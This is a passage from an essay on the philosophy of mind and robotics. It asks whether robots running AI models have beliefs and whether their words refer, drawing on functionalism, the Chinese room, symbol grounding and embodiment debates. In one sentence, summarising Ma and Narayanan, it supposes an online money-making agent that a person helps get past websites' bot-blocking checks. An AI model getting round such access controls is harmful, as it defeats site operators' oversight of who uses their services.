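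They also examined a task in which the robot pours wine into a mug twice. The camera images after the first and second pours look almost the same. The researchers compared the network's numbers at these two moments using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity was 0.99 for the current images and 0.22 for the hidden states. When they forced the model to write "pour the wine into the mug" at both moments, the similarity of the hidden states was still only 0.25. If anything in this robot amounts to a belief that it has already poured once, it is in the hidden states rather than the text.

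A record of the pours might still have no effect on the arm. Freire, Nahon and colleagues stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that researchers may be able to read information from a model's inner states even if the model makes no robust use of it. Grant and colleagues found this in robot models.

The best way to test whether an inner state works as a belief is to change it and see whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 with a language model that they had trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a separate program could work out from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When Li and colleagues altered this internal record of the board, the model's behaviour changed. This is good evidence that the record functioned in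 some ways as a belief about the board would.

Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching, a similar intervention, on robot models, but they traced the influence of an instruction rather than a belief about the room. A closer equivalent would be to change Rob's internal record of where the cup is, keep the instruction and camera images the same, and see whether Rob opens a different drawer.

Language models' written reasoning also calls for some caution. Freire and colleagues cite findings that it is sometimes counterproductive, and an interpretation of it as noisy reasoning influenced by memorised associations. ActMem's text had a milder fault, because "pour the wine into the mug" was accurate but left out the count. People also leave things out when they explain themselves, and sometimes sincerely give the wrong reason. So an unreliable explanation doesn't show that a robot has no beliefs,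 but its owner shouldn't rely on it to find out what the robot believes.

### Beliefs, or only "functional understanding"

Philosophers who accept much of this evidence still disagree about whether to call such states beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Freire and colleagues object that these models can become less accurate over long conversations. They add that a more consistent model might just be better at seeming to have a mind.

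Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against existing theories of mind. They conclude that the models represent the world, because the models' inner states carry information about it and affect what they produce. They think it is still open whether the models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from programs that break a coding job into parts, test the result and revise the plan. The worry that a language model can't do much except write doesn't apply to one that controls a robot.

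Lin (2026) says in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these models have "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have human-like understanding or unified beliefs and intentions. He would use the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles.

A functionalist can accept that last recommendation but not the idea that functional understanding is second best. For a functionalist, a state that plays the carefully specified role of a belief is a belief, not a lesser version of one. Some of Lin's reasons concern the roles themselves, such as the models' lack of lasting learning and of a stable inner state, and ActMem and the forgetting scores show that robots have related problems. His other reasons, that the models have no body and no experience, count against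 a functionalist only if belief requires a body or experience.

### A nation acting out a brain

Block's best-known objection is that something could fill all the roles and still have no mind. He imagines a human-like body without a brain, connected by radio to a billion people in China. Satellites display a letter that stands for the system's current state. Each person handles one entry in a machine table that describes a particular human being. One person might wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the body would respond to anything as that human being would.

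A functionalist can dismiss Block's other example, the machine that looks up every reply, because it lacks the right inner organisation. The nation has that organisation by design, yet it is hard to believe that the nation as a whole feels pain when someone pinches the body.

Putnam had tried to exclude cases of this kind, such as swarms of bees, by requiring that a creature in pain have no parts that are themselves organised as creatures capable of pain. Block responds with a thought experiment in which tiny aliens fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. A traveller who ate food made of these ships for years would eventually be made mostly of them, and would surely still think and feel.

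Block admits that intuitions are unreliable here, since grey brain tissue doesn't look likely to have feelings either. But we know from our own case that brains can have them. We can also explain the nation's winces without assuming it has feelings, because its designers set out to copy ours. Similarly, when a robot that learned from recordings made by people reaches for a cup, the movement looks purposeful partly because training rewarded the robot for reproducing purposeful movements.

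His doubt is mainly about experience, however, and the example is weaker against functionalism about belief and desire. Suppose the body opens a drawer to get a cup, tries the next drawer when the first is empty, and stops looking when someone says that all the cups are next door. Saying that the nation wants a cup seems much less absurd than saying that it is in pain. People already say that companies want things and governments believe things. Some may mean this only figuratively, but the description would fit the nation far better than it fits any company.

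### How close the match has to be

Even a functionalist who isn't troubled by the example of the nation has to decide how closely a robot's states must match those of people, which is the question of grain. If the grain is coarse, the motorised drawer has beliefs, a mistake Block calls liberalism. If it is very fine, the role of a belief might include everything psychologists discover about human memory and reasoning, so an intelligent alien with a different psychology would believe nothing. Block calls this chauvinism, and argues that no version of functionalism avoids both.

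Lewis allows for an imperfect match. Peacock would still be Y even if the detective were wrong about when Y went to the attic. Similarly, beliefs need to satisfy only most of the platitudes about belief. But Lewis gives no rule for how close the match must be, and he concedes that the idea of a near match is hard to analyse. Such a rule would matter for Rob, whose inner states might respond well to evidence in view but be hard to use for new goals.

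He also holds that either all mental terms apply or none do. This makes it difficult to grant a robot beliefs but no desires, because the definition of each depends on something filling the role of the other. On this view, Rob can't believe that there is a cup in the drawer if none of its states comes close enough to wanting a cup.

The word "believes" may be vague, as "bald" is, and current robots may be borderline cases. That would explain why people who agree about what a robot can do, and even about how it works, still disagree about whether it believes anything. It would also mean that more measurements might not end the disagreement.

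### What robots can do for functionalism

Lewis sets out his argument that mental states are brain states in three lines:

Mental state M = whatever occupies causal role R

Neural state N = whatever occupies causal role R

Therefore, mental state M = neural state N

He thinks the first line is true by definition and the second is for physiologists to establish. If we replace N with a state of a robot, experiments on memory, forgetting and hidden states help to show whether the second line is true of the robot. They don't support the first line, which is functionalism itself, and Searle could still deny it.

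Robots are also less useful to functionalists than octopuses are. Putnam could use the octopus against the brain-state theory because he and his readers already agreed that octopuses feel pain and hunger. People don't agree that robots believe or want anything, so someone who thinks beliefs are brain states can say that a robot has only a substitute for beliefs.

A robot that keeps track of a block under a cup, and reaches for that cup when the block is out of sight, already fills a small part of the role of a belief. This is still a reply to a more modest doubt, that only a brain could fill such intricate roles. If that were true, multiple realisability would make little practical difference to the prospects for artificial minds.

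## How a robot's words and inner states could be about things

A state inside a robot can function in some ways like a belief about a cup, even if it isn't clear what makes the state about the cup. Searle thought that no program could make its states about anything, whatever roles they played, and that giving the computer a camera and arms wouldn't help. His opponents have tried to explain what could make a robot's states about things.

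### The Chinese room and the robot

In Searle's thought experiment of 1980, he sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes, looks up what to do with them and passes other characters back. The rulebook is a computer program written out for a person to follow, and it works so well that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. One can set out the argument, with its extension to robots, as follows:

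1. In the room, Searle runs the program.
2. Searle understands no Chinese.
3. If Searle understands no Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
5. A robot's camera and motors only add more symbols for the program to handle.
6. So running the program inside a robot is not enough either.

People who give the systems reply deny premise 3. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His opponents can reply that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker would have no access to the Chinese set.

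People who give the robot reply accept the conclusion about programs in step 4 but deny premise 5. A robot can see a rose and pick it up, so its symbols are connected to roses in a way that the characters in the room are not. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. He adds that anyone who gives the robot reply has conceded that understanding takes more than a program.

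The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in a commentary published with Searle's paper, agreed that a program alone isn't enough but defended the idea that a robot's symbols could have meaning. He thought that symbols get their meaning from the right kind of causal link to the world. He argued that a link running through a man shuffling papers in a robot's head may be the wrong kind, so its failure doesn't show that every link would fail. Searle replied that an outside cause alone could not give a symbol meaning.

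Searle's answer to the robot reply depends heavily on premise 3. The man in the robot doesn't know where his characters come from, but this matters only if he is the one who would have to understand, and no single cell in a person's visual system knows about roses either. Fodor's position also has a gap, because he still needs to explain which causal links are the right ones.

### Getting out of the dictionary

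In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more characters, so the learner never reaches the things they stand for.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed in 1968, to illustrate the difficulty. SHRDLU obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a virtual world of blocks. But the word "block" corresponded to blocks only because Winograd had written the correspondence into the program.

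Harnad's solution was to ground some symbols in sensory input. The machine would keep copies of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors and learn which features distinguish one category from others. It could then learn more words from descriptions. For instance, a machine that can already recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

Robots with multimodal models seem to have what Harnad asked for. Rob can define a rose, find one and carry it to the bin. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking words to images only links representations within the same system. Something else still has to make the image representation about a rose rather than a pattern of pixels.

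They support this with a thought experiment in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's interactions with the world.

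A robot at work is in a better position, because the rose in front of it affects its camera, and its arm affects the rose. But action models learn largely from recordings, so the thought experiment still applies to much of their training.

### A fresh rose taken for a faded one

Suppose Rob's owner tells it to throw out the one faded rose among the dozen in the vase. In the yellow lamplight, a fresh white rose looks brown on Rob's camera, and Rob picks that one. Just before its arm moves, Rob enters an inner state, F, that normally occurs when it sees a faded rose.

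If F is about faded roses, Rob got something wrong. If F is about whatever triggers it, F was accurate, and Rob only did something its owner didn't want. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. They want a theory of content to explain how a state can be wrong, without relying on anyone's interpretation of the state.

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. A fresh rose under a yellow lamp caused F, so F was about a fresh rose and Rob made no mistake. No state could be wrong on this theory, because each new cause would become part of what the state means. F would mean "faded rose, or fresh rose under a yellow lamp".

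Fodor later proposed a repair. Fresh roses under the lamp set off F only because faded roses do, and not the other way round. With a better camera, fresh roses would stop setting off F, but faded ones would still do so. F is therefore about faded roses, and Rob was wrong. By the same reasoning, though, F seems to be about brown-looking petals rather than faded roses, since faded roses set off F only by looking brown. On that reading F was accurate, because the petals did look brown.

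Fred Dretske based his theory on information. In his strict sense, F carries the information that a rose is faded only if every rose that sets it off is faded. Suppose that under the lamp F comes on for the faded rose and for one of the eleven fresh ones. Then

P(faded | F) = 1/2

which is less than the 1 that Dretske requires. F doesn't carry the information that the rose is faded, so it can't carry it falsely. One could ask only that F raise the probability, here from 1/12 to 1/2. But smoke raises the probability of fire, and smoke without fire isn't a mistake by the smoke. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system must also use the correlation, for example to guide what it does about fires, and say that even this doesn't explain error.

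Dretske's own solution was that F gets its meaning during a learning period. If Rob learned in good light, when only faded roses set off F, then F came to mean "faded" and could later be false. But a fresh rose under a yellow lamp would also have set off F during training, and it seems arbitrary for F's meaning to depend on whether anyone showed Rob one.

Conceptual-role theories are the closest to functionalism, because they derive a state's content from its relations to other states. F leads Rob to write "this rose is past its best", to predict that the petals will drop and to head for the bin. These relations are the same whichever rose triggered F. So F means "faded" even when the rose is fresh, and Rob was wrong. However, F's relations also include Rob's tendency to go into F under yellow lamps, and the theorist needs a reason to exclude it.

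Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general difficulty. Countless networks of states could fit together equally well, so something besides the relations among states has to connect a particular state to roses. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may lie entirely in how they connect other words. "Not" seems to be another such word, but π0.5 usually performed the forbidden action when an instruction began with "do not".

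Function-based theories, which philosophers call teleosemantic, also take history into account. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and natural selection kept them because they did. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that responds when no edge is there misrepresents. If training strengthened F because F tracked faded roses, then tracking them is likewise F's function. So when F failed under the lamp, Rob made a mistake. It would still be a mistake if F failed often. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than failing to notice a real predator.

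This is the most natural account of Rob's error, but it depends on what the training selected for. If every faded rose in the recordings was brown and no fresh one was, tracking brown petals worked just as well as tracking faded roses. Philosophers have the same argument about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. They disagree about whether the frog's inner states are about flies or about small dark things.

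Engineers could narrow down what Rob's inner states could be about by adding recordings in which fresh roses look brown under a lamp and the demonstrator leaves them alone. Tracking brownness would then no longer be enough to match what the demonstrator does. The engineers would also have to vary the instruction, because a word that never makes a difference in training gets no function from it.

### A copy with no history

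Donald Davidson's Swampman is a problem for any theory that bases meaning on history. In a 1987 paper, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them.

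A function-based theorist has to say something similar, because nothing selected Swampman's states for anything. At first they have no content, although they could acquire some as he learns. Many people find this absurd, since he would answer questions as well as Davidson did. Some defenders accept the conclusion, arguing that a heart that came together by chance would likewise pump blood without having that as its function.

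Engineers routinely copy one trained network into many robots. They do so because the network worked, so a function-based theorist can say that the copies, unlike Swampman, inherit the original's functions.

In a closer parallel, a random-number generator would happen to produce exactly the numbers in Rob's network. A robot that ran on those numbers would pick the same fresh rose under the same lamp, but on a function-based theory its state F would be about nothing, so it would have made no mistake. A functionalist who defines mental states by their present causes and effects must say that the two robots have the same mental states. No test of the finished robots could settle this disagreement, because both robots work in exactly the same way.

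### Whether words can refer without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply these theories to neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than symbols. Their vector grounding problem is whether those vectors can be about anything outside the network, independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by grounding the word "rose":

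- referential grounding connects it to actual roses;
- sensorimotor grounding connects it to images of roses or to the movements for picking one;
- relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "flower" and "thorn";
- communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they mean the same rose; and
- epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a database about cut flowers.

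*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to the thing it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

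They think a language model with no body can meet both. People write about roses because of their dealings with roses, so the text carries information about roses to the model. The route is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have heard or read about it.

For the history of selection, they point to the stage of training in which people rank a model's answers. If people prefer true answers, training keeps the states that help to produce them, and a false answer is then a malfunction. But people can rank only by what seems true to them, so training may select for answers that convince them. The function is therefore as uncertain as it was for brown petals.

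In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a body isn't enough for reference either. In their view, if a language model is attached to a robot and translates requests into commands for a separate controller, the model's words gain no new connection to things. They think newer action models, including Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, are different. These models learn from images, language and movement together, and training keeps some of their inner states because those states help the robot change the world in a particular way.

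This is plausible, but flow matching trains π0.5 to reproduce recorded movements, without checking whether the rose ended up in the bin. Training keeps the states that help π0.5 copy demonstrators who succeeded, so the states' connection to success still depends on those people. Training on the robot's own successes and failures would make that connection more direct.

The post also leaves open which part of an AI system has the content. For Rob's orchestrator, "faded" might refer to faded things, but for the action model it might refer to little more than a shade of brown.

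Their critics object to different steps. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same words can express different things on different occasions, that only the speaker's intentions settle which, and that language models lack the intentions that would give their words a meaning. That would be a serious problem for Rob too, whose closest equivalent of an intention is a written plan.

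Harnad rejects the comparison with uranium. He argues that people can learn about uranium from descriptions because they have already grounded enough other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", in their own experience. A learner who got every word from descriptions would have only words defined by other words, as in a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a chain of causes and a history of selection are enough to make words be about things, whether or not the learner has experienced anything, but their opponents deny this.

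A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how such a model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, such as the circuit that holds an oven at a set temperature. People select the controller's states, too, because they guide successful behaviour. One could accept that the controller has a state about temperature, since being about something requires much less than understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their argument doesn't show that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding may be necessary for understanding without being sufficient. A robot whose word "faded" has no connection to faded things can't understand its owner's request, however well it does otherwise.

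In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about bodies. They define intelligence as the ability to be motivated by goals, predict signals, understand causes and learn from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict without it, but that the other three abilities do. An agent can't rank one state of the world above another, or learn what its actions cause, without some connection to a world outside its symbols. But that world could be digital. They imagine an agent that earns money online by selling software, tries new methods and expands the ones that make money. A person helps it get past the checks that websites use to block bots.

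Ma and Narayanan hold that having a body brings grounding with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, though they too deny that grounding requires a body. The results on ignored instructions favour Coelho Mollo and Millière, because a robot can have arms and a camera while the words it receives have almost no effect on what it does. Ma and Narayanan don't count physical intuition as part of intelligence, so their argument doesn't show that an agent without senses could grasp a word like "faded".

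Colour words may be a particularly hard case for text-only models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares such a model to a person born blind, who learns from language what animals look like. Blind people's knowledge of this mostly matches sighted people's, but it differs on colour. Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations among words and that the rest has to come from the senses.

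A body may also make words much easier to learn, even if it isn't strictly necessary. A paper in *Social Robots with AI* argues this from morphological computation, the idea that a body's form does work that a brain or program would otherwise have to do. A soft gripper, for instance, moulds itself to a cup without anyone calculating the position of each finger. The paper expresses the argument using conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Applied to language, the idea is roughly that

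K(language | bodily experience) < K(language)

A child who has put toys into boxes already has the ideas of an object and a container, and has less left to learn when she hears "in". A language model has to work these ideas out from enormous amounts of text. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model. This comparison fits the argument that having a body makes language easier to learn, but doesn't prove it, because children differ from language models in many other ways. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that words can't refer to things without a body.

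### Looking for grounding inside networks

Researchers have also looked for grounding in the networks themselves. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn that "book" in a note goes with the spoken "book".

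They tested 100 nouns. In one example, the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the network has to complete the child's sentence "I love this". They then replaced the book in the note with something else, such as a toy. For each noun, they averaged the following quantity over ten contexts and the 99 replacements:

log [P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | other scene)]

If the network gives the spoken "book" a probability of 0.2 when the scene contains a book and 0.02 when it contains a toy, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. A network that ignored the scene would score zero. Transformers, the design behind most language models, developed clearly positive scores. As training went on, the effect had less and less to do with how often the two forms of a word had appeared near each other. An older design, the LSTM, showed little effect.

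Attention heads are components of a transformer that move information from one part of the input to another. In a 12-layer transformer, Wu and colleagues found a few heads, concentrated in the middle layers, that carried information from the scene to the point where the network predicts the word. Switching these heads off raised the network's average surprisal at the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, so the word's probability fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left surprisal at 4.76. The researchers got a similar but weaker result when they replaced the notes with photographs.

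The experiment with notes shows a link between two sets of symbols, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be viewed as a study of how symbols are bound together. Harnad's dictionary also links symbols to symbols. The photographs make a better case for reference, because light from a real object helped to produce each one. The results with photographs show that a network can learn to use what is in a picture when it predicts a word. A function-based theorist would count that as part of what reference requires, but the networks learned to predict dialogue and never had to do anything with the objects.

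Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained ten networks to control a simulated agent in a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The networks learned from 10,000 demonstrations of 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", and succeeded 85% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. They had no earlier training on language, so whatever they learned about the words came from learning to carry out the instructions.

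Milano and Nolfi then compared how these networks and several language models arrange the 108 instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 15 others that each network represents most similarly, then measured how much the lists from two networks overlapped. The overlap between these networks and language models such as Llama was about 0.7, compared with 0.13 for random vectors. Language models of the same type overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi conclude that language and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

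The agreement may be much coarser than that suggests. The instructions combine six opening phrases with three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others. Suppose that two networks group instructions by opening phrase and otherwise arrange them at random. Lists of k neighbours would then overlap by k/17 on average:

| Neighbours compared | Action networks and Llama | Grouping by opening phrase alone | Random vectors |
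|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The measured overlap in every row is slightly below what grouping by phrase would produce, so the results don't show that the networks agree about anything finer, such as which colours or objects are alike. The networks do distinguish "pick up" from "avoid", but that falls far short of a shared understanding of keys and balls. Milano and Nolfi also warn that their measures don't test causal grounding.

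Other studies have found finer agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes one in which researchers matched ten categories of image to their names without any paired examples. They compared the pattern of similarities among the images with the pattern among the words. In a small trial, their best result was all ten correct.

But a shared pattern isn't the same as reference. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the Portuguese word for "dragon" has the same neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The patterns match although there are no dragons. Two networks could likewise relate "faded" to "old" and "brown" in exactly the same way without either having a state that is about faded roses.

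### A robot that argues about what it sees

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who devised the case of Rob, claim to have solved a version of the symbol grounding problem with their robot PERI.2. Their abstract in *Social Robots with AI* lists Bringsjord among those who had doubted that anyone could build a robot that really understood the request.

Rob's software, as they describe it, contains a formula for "There's exactly one faded rose in the vase". In standard logic, it might be

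∃x [FadedRose(x) ∧ ∀y (FadedRose(y) → y = x)]

or in words, something is a faded rose in the vase, and any faded rose in the vase is that same thing. A program can work out from this that none will be left once Rob has thrown one away. It could do so equally well if "FadedRose" stood for ripe pears in a bowl, which is Harnad's problem in a single line.

PERI.2 is meant to overcome this problem by combining social planning, perception, attention and causal reasoning. For example, the robot decides in advance where to direct its attention, and it can withdraw a conclusion about causes when it finds a better argument against that conclusion. Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrate the robot in an environment called Logi-Forms, which it can navigate intelligently only by reasoning about other people. They also expect a robot like Rob to recognise that a faded rose might be an awkward present for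 someone it is supposed to show love to.

Under the yellow lamp, a robot that could weigh arguments about what it sees might conclude that the rose looks brown, remember that the lamp makes white things look brown, and carry the rose to a window to check its color before throwing it away. It would then be treating its own state F as possibly wrong. The theories of content explain how an observer could call F a mistake, even if the robot couldn't find the mistake itself.

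Searle would say that the thought about the lamp is only another formula. Fodor could reply that both formulas now depend on the rose in the right way, since a different rose at the window would have changed the robot's conclusion. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they may have solved only a version of the problem. A robot that checks its conclusions against the world does more than one that only looks and reaches, but its checks also consist of inner states, and a theory of content still has to explain what makes those states about the rose.

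## Whether understanding needs a living body or conscious experience

Some philosophers doubt that causes, roles and training histories could ever make a robot's state be about a rose, because they think robots lack something more basic. Some argue that things have meaning only for a being with something at stake, and that only living beings have anything at stake. Others argue that understanding requires conscious experience. People often combine the two arguments, but either could be right without the other. A plant is alive and probably experiences nothing, and a machine could conceivably have experiences without being alive.

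### The rat in the jeans

John Haugeland complained in a 1979 essay that "computers don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, retells his story about a woman whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran so far up her trouser leg that she might have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly let down her jeans in front of passers-by and pulled it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment, which takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

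This now looks wrong as a claim about translation, since current language models have little trouble with such a story. But Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends a version that doesn't depend on how well machines translate. On this version, nothing understands words unless it cares, so engineers couldn't build a system that understands words and then add caring to it. A model that picks the right German word without caring would still have understood nothing. This protects the view from counterexamples, but its defenders then need some other reason to believe it.

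In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland said that a state can be about something only if the thing itself can make it right or wrong. In science, a theory allows only some results, and an experiment may produce others. Someone who didn't care about such a conflict couldn't be a scientist, and sometimes the only honest response is to give up the whole theory. Haugeland concluded that original intentionality, at least of the human kind, depends on people who take responsibility for getting things right. He was confident that computers can't do this, because a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program, whereas a person can refuse to follow a rule she thinks is wrong.

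Function-based theories of content allow that a cell in the visual system can misrepresent an edge without caring whether it is right. Haugeland was describing something more demanding, which he thought only humans have, as far as anyone knows. A robot without it might still understand as much as a dog does when looking for its ball.

### Needing to stay alive

Enactive philosophers start with much simpler creatures. A living cell makes its own membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that make it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called self-producing systems like this autopoietic. If the process stops for long, the cell falls apart, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad for it. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because it keeps the bacterium going. Enactive philosophers think meaning begins with things being good or bad for an organism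 in this way. A robot, by contrast, gets its parts from a factory and doesn't fall apart when someone switches it off.

The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs applies this idea to human understanding. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, quotes and criticises his work of 2022. One can set out Fuchs's argument as follows:

1. To understand people, one must share their form of life.
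2. Only a living being can share it, because it includes being born, needing food and warmth, and having to die.
3. Only self-producing systems are alive, and no machine is one.
4. So no machine can understand people.

The second premise, that one has to be alive to share a form of life, matters most to the argument. Many philosophers accept some version of the first, which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. The third is open to doubt, since biologists disagree about what life is and a silicon robot might conceivably meet the definition of a self-producing system. But whether machines can be alive matters only if the second premise is true.

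Sunday Grève argues that Wittgenstein would have rejected the second premise. On his reading, a form of life is a pattern of activity. For example, someone can point at the shape of a blue vase or at its colour with exactly the same movement. Which one they are pointing at depends on what happens before and after, and on the wider practice of pointing things out. Copying a movement isn't enough for having a mind, or a well-played string puppet would have one. Similarly, a dog trained to howl when nothing hurts isn't pretending to be in pain, because the rest of the practice of pretending is missing. Sunday Grève concludes that a machine could take part in human patterns of activity whether or not it was alive.

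Fuchs could reply that some of these activities involve needs, so a robot that sat through dinner without needing food would not be sharing a meal. This is plausible for eating but less so for fetching a cup, since a waiter who isn't thirsty still understands an order for water. The waiter has been thirsty before, but he also understands orders for dishes he has never wanted.

Fuchs gives another answer: hunger, thirst and pain are felt, and the feeling of being alive underlies all thinking. He says robots lack a living "and thus phenomenal" body. This answer draws on the argument from experience, whereas the argument from life alone has to show that need matters even if nobody feels it.

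Sunday Grève also suspects that the objection appeals to people mainly because they favour their own kind, a bias he compares to sexism and racism. He admits that a biased belief can still be true.

### How much of a body a robot has

Robots have bodies, but *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) calls the AI-driven robots of 2022 to 2024 only "weakly embodied". Its checklist measures how much the body contributes to a task. For example, a housefly's eye has more closely packed facets at the front. When the fly moves forward, objects at its sides cross its view faster than objects ahead. The spacing compensates for this, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit works across the whole eye. Some walking machines rely on their bodies even more, walking by physics alone with no sensors or motors.

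In the robots that Hoffmann and Patni reviewed, a large model handled almost all the control. Engineers often represented an arm by just the position of its gripper, and the model updated its commands only three to ten times a second.

They also criticise how these robots learn, comparing it with an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in darkness, then put them in an arena in pairs. One kitten walked around while the other sat in a trolley that moved with the first, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked could later place their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at an approaching object. A robot that learns from recordings of a person operating it by remote control resembles the kitten in the trolley. Unlike the kitten, it can learn from the motor commands if the recordings include them, but it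 can't try out its own actions and see what happens.

The criticism of how robots move is partly out of date. π0.5 learns commands for each joint, and Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's whole body. The criticism of how they learn is still fair, because most of their skill comes from human demonstrations. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), robots would probably need substantially better algorithms to learn as people do, through their own activity and dealings with others.

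But even a robot that passed every item on this checklist might have nothing at stake. For example, a machine that walks by physics alone uses its body very well but loses nothing if it falls over.

Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* that, to understand, a robot needs an active body, experience ordered in time, and social skills. They imagine showing someone an Aramaic word and then the object it names. If the person has never seen anything like the object, it is just another symbol to her.

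Their examples come from human development. An infant who has carried objects will look ahead to where another person is taking one. Someone who has learned that hands and elbows can both push will open a door with an elbow when her hands are full. Children of five to seven can judge the weight of a box by watching an actor carry it. These examples show that people's experience shapes what they perceive, but they don't rule out other ways to learn what words mean.

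Robots also have some of what Incao and colleagues want. Apollo switched hands when it dropped a bottle, ActMem uses about two minutes of earlier video, and Sophia remembers facts about the people it meets. But these robots lack a single history that belongs to one agent and affects what it cares about. In an Aeon essay, a researcher who works on robot selves suggests that this might start with telling one's own body from everything else. An animal has to make this distinction, at least to avoid eating itself, and a robot with a body to protect would have a similar use for it.

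### Robots that look after themselves

Living things survive by homeostasis, which means keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a similar task, and making them from soft materials full of sensors so that they could register damage to themselves. They hoped that such a robot would judge its actions by how they affected its own condition. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, including Damasio, argue that multimodal models need internal states and drives as well as contact with the outside world.

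*Mortal Computation* (2023) describes an early self-regulating machine, the homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s to keep a variable within a set range. If the variable stayed out of range for a while, a relay chose new settings at random, without needing to represent what was wrong, and the device tried again.

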